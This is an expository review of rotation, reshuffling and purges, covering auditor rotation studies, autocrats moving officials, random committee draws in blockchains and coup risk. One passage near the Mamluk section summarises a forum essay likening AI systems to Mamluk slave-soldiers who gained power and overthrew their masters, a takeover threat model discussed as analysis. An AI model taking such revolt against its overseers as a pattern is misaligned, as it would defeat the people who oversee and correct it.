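Florio reviewed 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022 and classified 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. This near-tie provides little evidence about the effect of a compulsory rule, because 52 of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation concerned countries that had never required it. These studies often compared companies that had kept their auditors for a long time with companies that had not. But a company may keep its auditor because the audits are good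 or because the auditor is easy to please, and the comparison does not show what happens when the law forces a change.

Italy provides better evidence, because it has required firm rotation since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran et al.) found that incoming firms charged 16% less than expected but worked 17% more hours in the first year, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Later fees were abnormally high and more than made up for the discount. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, apparently because the extra hours did not make up for what the new auditors didn't know about the client.

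A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), examined the end of the auditor's relationship with the client. Companies there appointed auditors for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran and colleagues expected better audits in the third term, when auditors no longer had reappointment as a reason to please the client. Using accruals as their main measure, they found that auditors did become more conservative in those last three years, meaning less willing to accept optimistic figures. Investors also seemed to trust the audited profits more.

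The prospect of inspection could explain the same result. Florio cites Lennox and Wu for the argument that a departing auditor is likely to work harder in the final year because the successor will scrutinise that year's work. But an auditor in her eighth year also knows the client better than she did in her second. The pattern could therefore reflect freedom from the need for reappointment, fear of a successor's scrutiny or greater experience. If experience is the main explanation, compulsory rotation removes auditors when they are at their best. The study also treats more conservative accounts as better, although excessive caution can mislead investors.

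The largest American study of partner rotation found little benefit. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB data for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory partner changes, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners spent longer with a client, and the researchers found little support for the idea that a new partner brings a useful "fresh look". As in Italy, new partners worked more hours for lower fees at first.

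This counts against the familiarity argument, but only over the periods the law allowed. The five-year limit applied throughout the study, so the study can't show how sceptical a partner would be after fifteen years. The limit may even be the reason quality didn't decline.

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), an earlier version of the study, found that changes of audit firm and early changes of partner caused more disruption than scheduled partner rotation and were more likely to affect audit quality. Companies often have a particular reason for an unscheduled change, such as a dispute with the auditor, which may explain some of the disruption. Even so, the finding fits the Italian evidence that replacing the whole firm is costly.

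So far, there is better evidence that changing audit firms loses knowledge of the client than that keeping the same firm erodes scepticism. Requiring both firms and partners to rotate may not solve the problem. Italy added partner rotation in 2006, and *Empirical evidence*, a research summary on the European Accounting Association's website, describes the likely trade-off: more frequent changes bring in a new perspective more often, but give each auditor less reason to put effort into understanding the client.

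### Successors who are not strangers

According to Gipper and colleagues, American audit firms prepare for a change of lead partner by "shadowing", in which the successor follows the previous year's audit. She then needs less time to learn the business, but she may also absorb her predecessor's assumptions and may hesitate to criticise decisions she watched him make. This could be one reason the researchers found so little sign of a fresh look by new partners.

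CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China raise doubts about whether rotation works. Chinese rules also let partners return to a client after a two-year break. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that a return was more likely when the client had faced larger audit adjustments, meaning corrections that auditors require before the company publishes its accounts, just before the break ended. Some of these clients may have had complicated accounts that needed an experienced auditor, while others may have wanted to get rid of a strict replacement. If the replacement expects her predecessor back in two years, she has a reason to go easy on the client, and he has less reason to fear what she will find.

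## Reshuffling officials and randomly assigned committees

An auditor or provincial governor who knows when they will leave and who will replace them can plan for both, and a governor could use that knowledge to plan a rebellion. Many rulers have therefore reshuffled their officials, leaving them unsure how long they will hold a post and where they will go next. Some blockchain networks similarly use repeated random draws to choose which computers approve transactions. The odds of these draws are known, so the benefits and drawbacks of reshuffling can be calculated in these networks.

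### Governors who never settle

A governor who wants to break away from his ruler needs soldiers who will follow him and landowners who will pay them. Winning the support of both takes years, and they take a risk by backing a governor whom the ruler may soon move to another province.

Debs (2007), in *On Dictatorships*, describes the "big shuffle", in which a ruler moves his delegates between jobs and promotes or demotes them at will. In Mughal India, a noble collected the taxes of a district, called a *jagir*, for about three years at most and sometimes for less than one. Most Ottoman governors of the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries stayed in a province for one to three years. In Zaire, Mobutu moved his regional commissioners every year from 1967 to 1970 and every three years after that. If the commissioners knew the three-year interval in advance, the later policy was closer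 to rotation.

The Ottoman case suggests what can happen when a ruler stops reshuffling officials. The empire needed money, and from 1695 it auctioned tax-collecting contracts that lasted for life. Local notables grew stronger, and eventually Muhammad Ali founded his own dynasty in Egypt. But that was more than a century later, and much else had changed by then. Short postings did not guarantee that an empire would hold together, either. The Mughal empire used them and still broke up, as regional nobles took Bengal, Awadh and the Deccan out of the capital's control.

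### Sideways instead of out

A ruler could also keep governors from settling in by dismissing them, but a dismissed official has little left to lose, and his colleagues may wonder who will be next. An official who is transferred keeps his rank and income, and can hope that the next post will be better.

Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the KGB, the security police, between 1994 and 2020. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) reports that two became secretary of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two went to run important state companies and only one retired. In 2020, after officials failed to foresee or prevent mass protests, Lukashenko moved those responsible to other posts, and almost no senior officials deserted him.

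Leaders of dominant parties may have particular reason to avoid dismissing ministers. Kroeger argues in *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* that dismissals in these regimes signal to everyone else that years of loyal service will not earn them a share of power. Leaders who rule through personal authority are freer to dismiss ministers. Kroeger also finds that cabinet reshuffles follow more distinct patterns over time under dominant parties. This should make them easier to anticipate, which removes some of reshuffling's advantage over rotation.

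Reshuffling can also help a ruler who knows that he has enemies but not who they are. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia was in this position after a failed coup in 1960. *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (Woldense, 2022) examined 34 years of appointments to middle and senior posts and found that the emperor relied heavily on officials from outside the centre of government in the period after the coup, but not before or after that period. Woldense argues that he was diluting an opposition he could not identify. Suppose three of ten palace officials are conspirators. If the emperor replaces five of the ten, chosen at random, with loyal outsiders, he can expect one or two conspirators to remain, and he does not have to investigate anybody. The method depends on the outsiders being more trustworthy than the people they replace.

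In one of Debs's models, reshuffling protects a ruler because it punishes officials, whereas Baturo and Olar argue that it works by reassuring them. A delegate in Debs's model knows whether he would govern well and can call on the population to revolt. If delegates live comfortably, only a capable one has much to gain from taking over, so people have reason to listen when he calls for a revolt. If constant reshuffling makes every delegate miserable, even an incompetent one wants the ruler's job, so people stop trusting such calls.

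The career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond in Zaire fits parts of both accounts. Mobutu made him foreign minister, then had him arrested in 1977. He was condemned to death, released in 1978 and made foreign minister again in 1979. He then served as prime minister, fled and publicly denounced the regime, but later returned to serve it as ambassador to the United States. His treatment could hardly have made him content, but he evidently still found the prospect of another post attractive.

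### What happened to autocrats who reshuffled

Baturo and Olar compared the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders in 109 countries from one year to the next between 1967 and 2020. They counted ministers as reshuffled if they held a new position or came back after an absence, and as dismissed if they left and never reappeared. They estimated how the rates of reshuffling and dismissal related to a leader's chance of losing office, adjusting for factors such as the leader's age, the country's wealth, protests and failed coups.

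A leader's estimated risk of losing office falls from 12% to 4% a year as the share of ministers reshuffled rises from its lowest to its highest level. The risk rises from 6.5% to 23.5% as the share dismissed increases across its own range. An ordinary change has a much smaller effect than these extremes. For a leader who faces a 10% risk, the study's coefficients imply that reshuffling another tenth of the cabinet would reduce it to about 8.8%, while dismissing another tenth would raise it to about 11.5%.

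The simple averages also suggest that dismissing fewer people matters more for staying in power than reshuffling more of them. Leaders who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18% of their cabinets a year, compared with 32% for other leaders. They reshuffled only slightly more, 20% a year compared with 18%.

Survival could instead explain the reshuffles, because secure leaders can safely keep their ministers. Baturo and Olar tested this and found that signs of a leader's strength, such as having founded the nation or led a revolutionary regime, did not significantly predict how often he reshuffled or dismissed ministers. Neither rate predicted whether he would die of natural causes in office, as it might have if the rates merely reflected some hidden feature of long-lasting regimes. These checks make the alternative explanation less likely, but Baturo and Olar acknowledge that observational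 data cannot establish causation.

Baturo and Olar count a minister who left and later came back as reshuffled, not dismissed. A leader who rules for twenty years has more time to recall a former minister than one who rules for three, so long survival could increase the number of reshuffles they count. Their main results hold when they count every departure as a dismissal. But their data record only that a minister changed jobs, not whether the change surprised him, so they are better evidence for moving people sideways than for moving them unpredictably.

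The findings on coups fit the theory less well. If reshuffling stops officials from organising against the ruler, reshuffled cabinets should make fewer coup attempts. Baturo and Olar found that reshuffling had no significant effect on coup attempts, although dismissals made them about 4.5 percentage points more likely. They consider the benefits of reshuffling partly psychological and did not directly test how it works. Perhaps officials who expect another post are less likely to desert during protests, as in Belarus. Reshuffling may also create new connections while it breaks old ones. Sergey Naryshkin, whom Vladimir Putin has moved six times, has worked in the presidential administration and the cabinet, presided over the lower house of parliament and run the foreign intelligence service. An official with that career has a weaker base in any one institution than a minister who stayed in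 one post, but knows far more people across the state.

After a failed coup, when a ruler has most reason to suspect people he cannot identify, reshuffles were associated with a larger fall in risk, and the harmful effect of dismissals disappeared.

### What the ruler gives up

Short and uncertain postings discourage honest projects as well as rebellions. Suppose a governor can dig a canal for 100 that will bring him an extra 30 a year, starting next year, for as long as he keeps the province. With a 10% chance of losing the province each year, he can expect to collect 270 in total, ignoring interest, so he digs. With a 40% chance, he can expect only 45, so he doesn't. A 40% chance of being moved also made the customs officer's corrupt bargain fail, so the same rate of reshuffling prevents both the bargain and the canal.

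The French traveller François Bernier imagined a Mughal tax-holder who reasoned, "We may be deprived of it in a single moment", and so took all he could from the peasants and left the land ruined. Debs notes that historians still disagree about how much damage the Mughal system did, and Bernier may have exaggerated. In Zaire, the authorities recognised that frequent transfers had "grave consequences" for the territorial service but kept making them.

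Debs explains this persistence with a model in which a successful investment shows the population that a delegate would make a good ruler. A ruler who is very hard to overthrow can welcome the investment, because even an admired delegate is no threat to him. A ruler of middling strength reshuffles any delegate who invests and becomes a threat. Delegates see this and invest less. Banning reshuffles would not necessarily help, because the ruler might then protect himself by leaving delegates no discretion, and the economy could do even worse.

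In *Strong Societies and Weak States*, Migdal (1988) asks why many Asian, African and Latin American states struggled to direct their own populations. Part of his answer is that leaders damaged their own administrations while trying to stay in power. According to a GSDRC summary, they "pulverised" the parts of the state that could have mobilised people for them.

Armies present the same dilemma, since the commander best able to defeat an enemy may also be best able to overthrow the government. *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch, 2018) discusses Iraq under Nouri al-Maliki and then presents two formal models. In one, a leader at risk of a coup chooses less able but more loyal commanders. In the other, the leader rotates commanders so that none becomes too powerful.

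Bausch tested both in laboratory experiments that varied how a leader could lose the position. In some groups a commander could remove the leader in a coup, in others the group held elections, and in the rest the leader was permanent. When a coup was possible, leaders were more likely to choose loyal commanders or to rotate them, accepting a less effective army to keep their position. Because the experiments changed only the threat to the leader, they give firmer evidence of cause than a comparison between real dictatorships, but they cannot show how many battles a real army would lose as a result.

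The results also raise doubt about whose interest reshuffling serves. Everyone in the group benefits from an effective army, but protection against a coup mainly benefits the leader. Similarly, a head of department who keeps moving her best database administrator may be protecting the company's data or only her own job.

At the national level, Baturo and Olar found no significant relationship between cabinet reshuffles and income per person, but income per person was about 0.8% lower when a leader dismissed a further tenth of his cabinet. Reshuffling may have done more harm in the Mughal case because of the kind of post involved. A *jagir* holder personally lost the return on a canal when he moved, whereas a minister who moves from transport to trade keeps his general experience and leaves a permanent staff behind. National income is also too broad a measure to detect a badly run province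 or a weaker army.

### Drawing a committee by lot

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, or nodes, keep jointly, without a central bank or company to decide which entries are valid. Having every node check every transaction would be slow in a large network, so some networks split the nodes into groups called shards, each with a committee that approves the shard's transactions. If corrupt nodes gathered in one committee, they could approve false payments. Networks usually guard against this by assigning nodes at random and redrawing the committees after a set period, called an epoch.

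Suppose 20% of the nodes in a very large network are corrupt, and a majority of a committee decides. A committee of three goes wrong if two or three of its members are corrupt, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

For a committee of five, the chance of three or more corrupt members is 0.058. Adding members lowers the chance of a corrupt majority because the corrupt share of a larger sample is usually closer to the network's 20%. If more than half the network is corrupt, adding members raises that chance. With 60% corrupt nodes, it rises from 0.648 in a committee of three to 0.683 in a committee of five.

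These figures treat each member as an independent draw, which is nearly right for a large network but can be quite wrong for a small office. *Carnot* (2023), which proposes a method for nodes to reach agreement, gives the exact distribution for the case where the number of corrupt nodes is fixed and nobody can fill two seats. If two of ten employees are corrupt, a randomly chosen committee of three has a corrupt majority with probability 8/120, or about 0.067. A committee of five cannot have a corrupt majority, because that would take three corrupt members.

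Real networks need much better odds than these. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates how large a committee must be to keep its chance of failure below about one in a million when 25% of all nodes are corrupt. If the committee's voting method fails once about a third of its members are corrupt, it needs more than 600 nodes, while a method that tolerates almost half needs only 80. The first method needs a larger committee because its limit is so close to 25% that a small random sample is too likely to reach it.

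A one-in-a-million chance of failure applies to a single draw of a single committee. A network that redrew twenty committees every day for ten years would make 73,000 draws and have roughly a 7% chance of at least one failure.

### Shorter capture, more holders

An organisation could draw a committee of three once and keep it for ten terms, or draw a new one every term. The expected share of terms with a corrupt majority is 10.4% either way, but reshuffling changes how those bad terms are distributed. If its members' honesty doesn't change, a permanent committee is nearly always either good throughout or bad throughout. Ten separate committees will probably include a bad one, since the chance that all ten are good is 0.896^10, or about 33%.

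| Over ten terms, with 20% of a large pool corrupt | One permanent committee of three | A new committee of three each term |
|---|---|---|
| Expected terms with a corrupt majority | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Chance of at least one such term | 10.4% | 67% |
| Chance that all ten terms are like this | 10.4% | about 1 in 7 billion |
| Chance that at least one corrupt member serves | 49% | 99.9% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm. If a corrupt committee approves false invoices, and an honest successor can find them and recover most of the money, the organisation gains a lot from having a new committee next term. It gains even more if the fraud takes time to set up. If a scheme needs a corrupt majority for three terms in a row, the chance of getting one is 10.4% with a permanent committee but less than 1% with reshuffling.

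If every committee member can read a secret, such as a list of informants, a single corrupt member can copy and sell it, and replacing that member doesn't undo the leak. A permanent committee of three has a 49% chance of including a corrupt member. After ten redraws, the chance that at least one corrupt person has served is 99.9%. Enlarging the committee protects against a corrupt majority but makes a leak more likely. With five members, the chance of including at least one corrupt person is 67% without any redraws. For secrets of this kind, the organisation would do better to choose a few people carefully and keep them in place.

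The same reasoning applies to a single post. If one in five officials is disloyal, a post with ten successive holders has an 89% chance of at least one disloyal holder, compared with 20% if the first holder stays. A ruler may accept this risk for a governor, who can do little in one year without a following, but has much less reason to accept it for the person who guards his bedroom.

### Whether the draw is really random

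These odds depend on corrupt members having no influence over which committee they join. *SoK* (2024), a survey of sharding methods, describes how they might gain that influence if committees never changed. A corrupt node could leave the network and rejoin until it was assigned to the committee it wanted, and others could do the same until there were enough of them to take control. Redrawing all the committees after each epoch disperses the corrupt nodes that have gathered in one.

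Someone who controls the draw doesn't have to wait for chance to produce a corrupt committee. If a manager can secretly discard results he dislikes and has ten attempts, his chance of getting a corrupt majority on a committee of three rises from 10.4% to 67%. If he can keep drawing until he gets one, he needs fewer than ten draws on average. The committee he announces will look no different from one chosen fairly the first time. A public draw guards against this if the organisation commits to using the first result.

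Networks face the same risk if a compromised node can influence the random number. In the Incognito network, for example, a central "beacon chain" shuffles the committees whenever it generates a new random number, according to *Sharding-Based Proof-of-Stake Blockchain Protocols* (2021). In the networks analysed there, a false entry needs approval from at least two thirds of both the shard's own committee and the beacon's committee. If each committee had three members drawn independently, and 20% of the network were corrupt, the chance of corrupt members making up at least two thirds of both would be about 1.1%. But the beacon chain also assigns the shard committees. If corrupt nodes controlled it and could bias the random number, they could fill the other committees with corrupt nodes, and the second approval would add little protection.

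A pool may also contain fewer independent members than its size suggests. In an open network, one person may be able to register many nodes under false identities, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 nodes are corrupt and their owner adds 500 more. The corrupt share rises to 47%, and the chance of a corrupt majority on a committee of three rises from about 10% to 45%, even though the draw is still fair. An employer can prevent this more easily because it usually knows how many people work for it.

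Reshuffling offers little protection once half of the pool is corrupt. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020) finds a very high chance of failure at that point, even with only seven shards. If half of a large network is corrupt, each committee with an odd number of members has a 50% chance of a corrupt majority, so the chance that all seven have honest majorities is below 1%.

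Members may also share a fault. If all nodes in the network run the same software, and there is a 20% chance that a flaw in it affects them all, every possible committee has a 20% chance of being bad. Adding members or drawing a new committee doesn't reduce that chance.

### Corruption after the draw

A fair draw limits the chance that people who are already corrupt will control a committee, but it does not stop anyone from bribing the members once they are chosen. To have a 10.4% chance of controlling a committee of three drawn from 1,000 people, a briber must corrupt about 200 of them in advance. If he can wait until after the draw, he can control the committee by bribing two of its members.

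Designers of blockchain networks deal with this by explicitly assuming that corrupting a node takes time. In the proof in *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021), an adversary who controls less than a third of the nodes can choose new targets as the network runs. But he must choose them before he sees the next round's committees, and corrupting them takes at least one round. By then the network has reshuffled enough nodes that, with high probability, every committee still has an honest majority. The proof would not hold if he could corrupt a node immediately after seeing the committees.

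In an office, the equivalent is the time a briber needs to find out who is on duty, contact them and agree a price. Organisations can lengthen it by keeping the roster secret, though a leak like the one in Mexico's customs administration would remove the delay. They can also shorten each term so that members leave before a briber reaches them, but they then have to draw more committees. If an organisation redraws its committee of three every week instead of every month, it will have about 43 committees in ten months instead of ten, and the chance that at least one starts with a corrupt majority rises from 67% to 99%.

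## Removal and the danger that it provokes revolt

A president has good reason to remove a general who commands the troops in the capital, because the general could use them to overthrow the government. But he could also use them to resist removal. A junior officer in the pay department is easy to dismiss, but the president gains little by doing so. Reshuffling reduces the risk of revolt, because a general who moves to another command still has something to lose. Removal takes his post away for good, so he has both a motive and the means to revolt from the time he expects it until it takes effect.

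### When revolt pays

Suppose the general values his post at 10. A successful revolt would gain him 20, a failed one would cost him 20, and removal would leave him with nothing, which counts as 0. If he has a 60% chance of success, revolt is worth

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4

Revolt is worth 4 to him and keeping the post is worth 10, so he stays loyal as long as he feels secure. If he thinks he will lose the post with probability *q*, staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *q*). That falls below 4 once *q* exceeds 60%, and revolt becomes the better choice. If revolt has only a 40% chance of success, it is worth −4. Even certain removal, worth 0, is better, so he never revolts.

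| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Value of revolt | When revolt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −4 | Never |
| 50% | 0 | Never |
| 55% | 2 | If he thinks removal more than 80% likely |
| 60% | 4 | If he thinks removal more than 60% likely |
| 70% | 8 | If he thinks removal more than 20% likely |
| 80% | 12 | Even if his post is secure |

Removals are therefore dangerous when they are slow or announced in advance. A president who announces in January that the general will retire in June raises *q* to almost 100% and leaves him in command for five months. It would be safer to reduce the chance that a revolt would succeed to 40% before announcing the retirement, perhaps by sending the regiments most loyal to the general elsewhere. But if the general guesses why the regiments are leaving, he may revolt before they go. Employers follow the same order when they close an administrator's accounts before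 telling her she has lost her job.

The general's decision to revolt depends on his belief about his removal, which may be wrong. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reviews research on how rulers protect themselves against coups, including Svolik's argument that officers in autocracies know little about their leader's plans. They may revolt because they wrongly think he is about to break his promises to them. A president who does not intend to dismiss anyone can still face a revolt if a rumour raises *q* above 60%.

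The general will also consider what happens to him after removal. If he expects prison, which he values at −10, staying quiet is worth 10 − 20*q*. A revolt with a 60% chance of success is then better for him than staying quiet if he thinks removal is more than 30% likely. If he thinks removal is more than 70% likely, even a revolt with a 40% chance of success is the better choice, so harsh treatment can provoke revolts that will probably fail. If he instead expects an embassy worth 5 to him, a revolt with a 60% chance of success is never better than staying quiet. This is one reason many autocrats prefer to move people sideways. A guarantee against dismissal would also keep *q* low, but it would protect disloyal generals as well as loyal ones.

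### The Mamluks of Egypt

In 1250 a new sultan of Egypt threatened to remove commanders who were well placed to resist, and they killed him. The commanders were Mamluks, a word that means "owned". For centuries, Muslim rulers had bought boys, many of them Turkic, from outside their lands, trained them for years as soldiers, converted them to Islam and then freed them. Two rules kept Mamluks from founding powerful families. Their sons could not become Mamluks, and their land grants returned to the state when they died.

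Sultan al-Salih Ayyub feared his own relatives, so he bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died during the campaign. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and ran the state with the help of the Mamluk commanders until his son Turanshah arrived to take the throne. The Mamluks played the decisive part in defeating the crusaders and capturing Louis. But Turanshah began replacing his father's men with his own, and on 2 May 1250 the Mamluks killed him.

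Turanshah had made *q* very high when the Mamluks' chance of success was also high. They had just won a war and knew each other well, while he had only recently arrived and depended on them for his army. The two rules did not help him, because they stopped Mamluks from passing power to their sons but did not stop living Mamluks from acting together.

The commanders made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then put a child from the old dynasty on the throne while they governed. Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years under 47 sultans, who lasted less than six years on average. A new sultan would usually replace his predecessor's senior Mamluks with his own comrades, so the Mamluks' own sultans risked the same kind of revolt that had killed Turanshah.

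A forum essay on AI risk compares the Mamluks with AI systems. In both cases, a ruling group creates powerful servants through long training meant to make them obedient. The Mamluks obeyed at first, gradually gained power and revolted during a succession crisis. They later took control of buying and training new Mamluks, which the essay likens to AI systems that can reproduce without human help. The essay concludes that initial loyalty does not guarantee lasting loyalty, and that servants can overthrow their masters without superhuman intelligence if they are better at their jobs than anyone else and can coordinate in a crisis. It also notes that Cairo prospered under the Mamluks and raises the question of whether people could be that lucky again.

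Several readers doubted that they could. One objected that AI systems might not need humans at all, so people would be safe only if the systems deliberately cared about them. Another observed that the Mamluks fell to the Ottomans, a stronger outside army, whereas AI systems that controlled all industry and research might never face a rival with better weapons. A third asked whether there would be one dominant AI system or many. If many fought each other, people could suffer whichever won.

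The comparison also depends on motive. The Mamluks wanted to keep their lives and positions, and the revolt calculation applies only to a holder who values the post. Researchers would have to establish separately whether a given AI system values its post.

### Purging while rivals are weak

Political scientists call it a purge when a ruler removes people because they might threaten him. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) argues that a purge is most likely to set off a coup when the danger of one is already high. Many political scientists had expected rulers to purge most at such times, because that is when they most need to.

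Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, waited until his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, was abroad before dismissing him in 1999, which should have made it hard for Musharraf to resist. But Musharraf's supporters in the army refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had occupied key state buildings and arrested both him and Sharif. Sharif had the formal authority to dismiss Musharraf but lacked the power to enforce the decision. Companies can face a peaceful version of this problem. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he returned within days.

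Sudduth builds this delay into a formal model. The ruler's senior officers, whom Sudduth treats as a single group, could overthrow him today with probability *p*₁ and in the next period with probability *p*₂. A purge of size *c* does nothing to their chances today, because the dismissed officers still have followers, but it reduces their later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). They put up with the purge if waiting leaves them no worse off than striking at once, which requires

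*p*₂/(1 + *c*) ≥ *p*₁

The largest purge they will accept is therefore *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1. Suppose their chance is 20% today but would normally recover to 40%. The ruler can choose *c* = 1, which halves the later chance to 20%. They then gain nothing by revolting now, and the purge makes their temporary weakness last. If their chance is 50% today and 40% later, they will not tolerate any purge, and in the model they revolt even without one because they expect to grow weaker. The model assumes that plotters who fail get nothing but are not punished further. If they would be killed for failing, they might accept a larger purge when their chances were poor.

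To test the theory, Sudduth needed to know when officers were weak, and argued that they are weak just after a successful coup. The coup shows that the new ruler had enough armed supporters to overthrow the old one. An officer who dislikes him will expect few others to join a second coup, and so won't join one himself. After a few years that evidence is out of date and plotting becomes easier again. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a 1969 coup and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and it failed.

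Sudduth studied 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and found military purges in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had come to power in a coup were less likely than others to lose power in one during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge officers during roughly their first six years. Other leaders were least likely to purge right after taking office, when their own risk of a coup was high.

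The same pattern appears when Sudduth estimates each leader's risk of losing power in a coup and compares it with the usual level in that country. The coefficients imply that when the risk is one percentage point below the usual level, the odds of a purge are about 8% to 11% higher. Leaders also removed higher-ranking officers at these times.

Sudduth did not count the removal of officers who had fought against the coup, which makes it less likely that the purges were just new rulers punishing the losers. The results also held after Sudduth excluded officers with close ties to the previous government. Nobody can observe how weak the officers really were, so Sudduth had to infer it from circumstances such as how the leader took power and how long he had ruled. This is a harder problem, because those circumstances may affect purges for other reasons. The data also come from news reports, so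 they omit purges that no journalist or historian noticed.

### After a failed coup

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. A failed attempt exposes some of the ruler's enemies and discourages others by showing that he can survive, so its aftermath is a good time for him to remove people. In Sudduth's data, leaders who had survived a coup attempt had about twice the odds of purging officers in a given year as leaders who had not.

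In *The Morning After*, Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2022) also looked at civilians by studying what happened to cabinet ministers. The data cover more than 23,000 ministers in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016 (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023, *Replication of The Morning After*). Cabinets lost more ministers after failed coups. The highest-ranking ministers and those responsible for defence or diplomacy were more likely to leave, while long-serving ministers and the ruler's political allies were more likely to stay.

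Rulers thus seem to have removed the ministers best placed to threaten them just after a failed attempt against them. Long service may have protected a minister because the ruler had had time to judge his loyalty. But a minister may equally have stayed in office because he had so much support that the ruler did not dare to remove him, and the data would not distinguish him from a minister the ruler trusted.

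Oswald and colleagues obtained exactly the same results from the original data and code, and similar results with several other statistical methods. Two of their checks weakened the findings. When they added measures of how the ruler had divided his armed forces to the model with the most control variables, the effect of failed coups was no longer statistically significant. When they replaced actual coup attempts with the estimated risk of an attempt, higher risk was still associated with more removals across years in the same country, but not across years under the same leader. Oswald and colleagues considered the findings robust, but a public atlas of replications lists the outcome for Bokobza and colleagues as mixed.

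The country comparison seems to contradict Sudduth, who found more purges when the risk was unusually low, but the two studies measured risk differently. Oswald and colleagues estimated the chance that someone would attempt a coup, largely from how many there had been recently and how long ago the last one was. Sudduth estimated the chance that a coup would succeed. Just after a failed coup, the estimated chance of another attempt can be high even though the surviving plotters are too weak to win. The studies also covered different people, and a defence minister may be easier to dismiss than an army chief.

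### Whom new rulers remove

The people who help a ruler take power in a coup have shown that they can overthrow a government. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) tracks what happened to 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as military juntas, that took power in coups between 1948 and 2000. It counts a member as purged only if the ruler expelled him from the ruling body and he lost all his other positions of power. Rulers purged 31 of the 289.

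| Members of the ruling body | Number | Purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security background, leading plotter | 82 | 17.1% |
| Military or security background, not a leading plotter | 114 | 3.5% |
| Civilian, leading plotter | 9 | 11.1% |
| Civilian, not a leading plotter | 84 | 14.3% |

Among members with a military or security background, leading plotters were almost five times as likely to be purged. Goldring and Matthews had also expected rulers to purge civilian plotters most, since civilians are less useful against foreign enemies and popular uprisings. They found no sign of this, but the data included only nine such people, one of whom lost his positions, so it can hardly settle the question. They chose the ruling bodies for variety and available records, not at random, and describe their findings as associations.

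These rulers removed dangerous people despite the risk, which fits Sudduth's argument that a successful coup gives them a period of relative safety. After the 1973 coup in Chile, General Augusto Pinochet shared power in a junta with the heads of the other armed services. When the air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, began working against him, Pinochet demanded his resignation. Leigh refused, and Pinochet expelled him from both the junta and the air force. Expelling him from the junta alone would have taken away his vote but left him in command of the air force.

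A ruler can also remove the obvious threats but overlook a less obvious one. After the 1968 coup in Iraq, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed the two generals who had led it with him. Saddam Hussein was among those who persuaded him to do so. Goldring and Matthews do not count Saddam as a leading plotter because he had played only a small part in the coup. In 1979 Saddam forced al-Bakr to resign and took his place.

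### What removal costs

Rulers also have to replace the people they remove. The junior officers who overthrew Egypt's monarchy under Gamal Abdel Nasser in July 1952 had promised to transform the country but had little experience of running it. They set up seven purge committees, placed officers in the ministries to write secret reports on officials, and allowed no appeals. *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* (Ketchley and Wenig, 2023) traces the careers of 674 senior officials in office just before the coup.

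The most senior officials, those with ties to the king and those in the security ministries were the most likely to lose their jobs. Officials with experience or a university degree tended to stay longer, as did those in specialised ministries such as economy and education. Competence gave officials only limited protection, because the officers prioritised removing the most threatening people, whatever their abilities.

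In armies, the loss of competence can lead to deaths. Saddam Hussein promoted officers mainly for loyalty, sometimes punished able ones to stop them from becoming too powerful, and restricted training and communication between commanders. Iraq's army then struggled with complex operations against Iran and in the Gulf War. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya used similar methods and fought poorly in Chad. Sudduth's review also describes a study by Pilster and Böhmelt of battles between 1965 and 1999. The study found that the more an attacking country had done to protect its ruler against coups, compared with the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed.

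This evidence bears more on the whole set of protective methods than on removal alone. Saddam and Gaddafi combined purges with several other measures, and Sudduth describes the battle study as evidence about counterbalancing, in which a ruler splits his forces into rival organisations. An army whose units are forbidden to train together could fight badly even if no commander had ever been removed. Brown and colleagues, whom Sudduth cites, also found that some rulers make up for a weakened army by using alliances or weapons of mass destruction against foreign enemies.

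*Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth, 2016) did not find that purges encourage rebels to start fighting again after a civil war, as would be expected if purges weaken armies. Across 1,024 country-years in autocracies that had already had a civil conflict, purges in general had no significant relationship with renewed fighting, while the removal of top officers was associated with a 75% lower risk of it in the following year.

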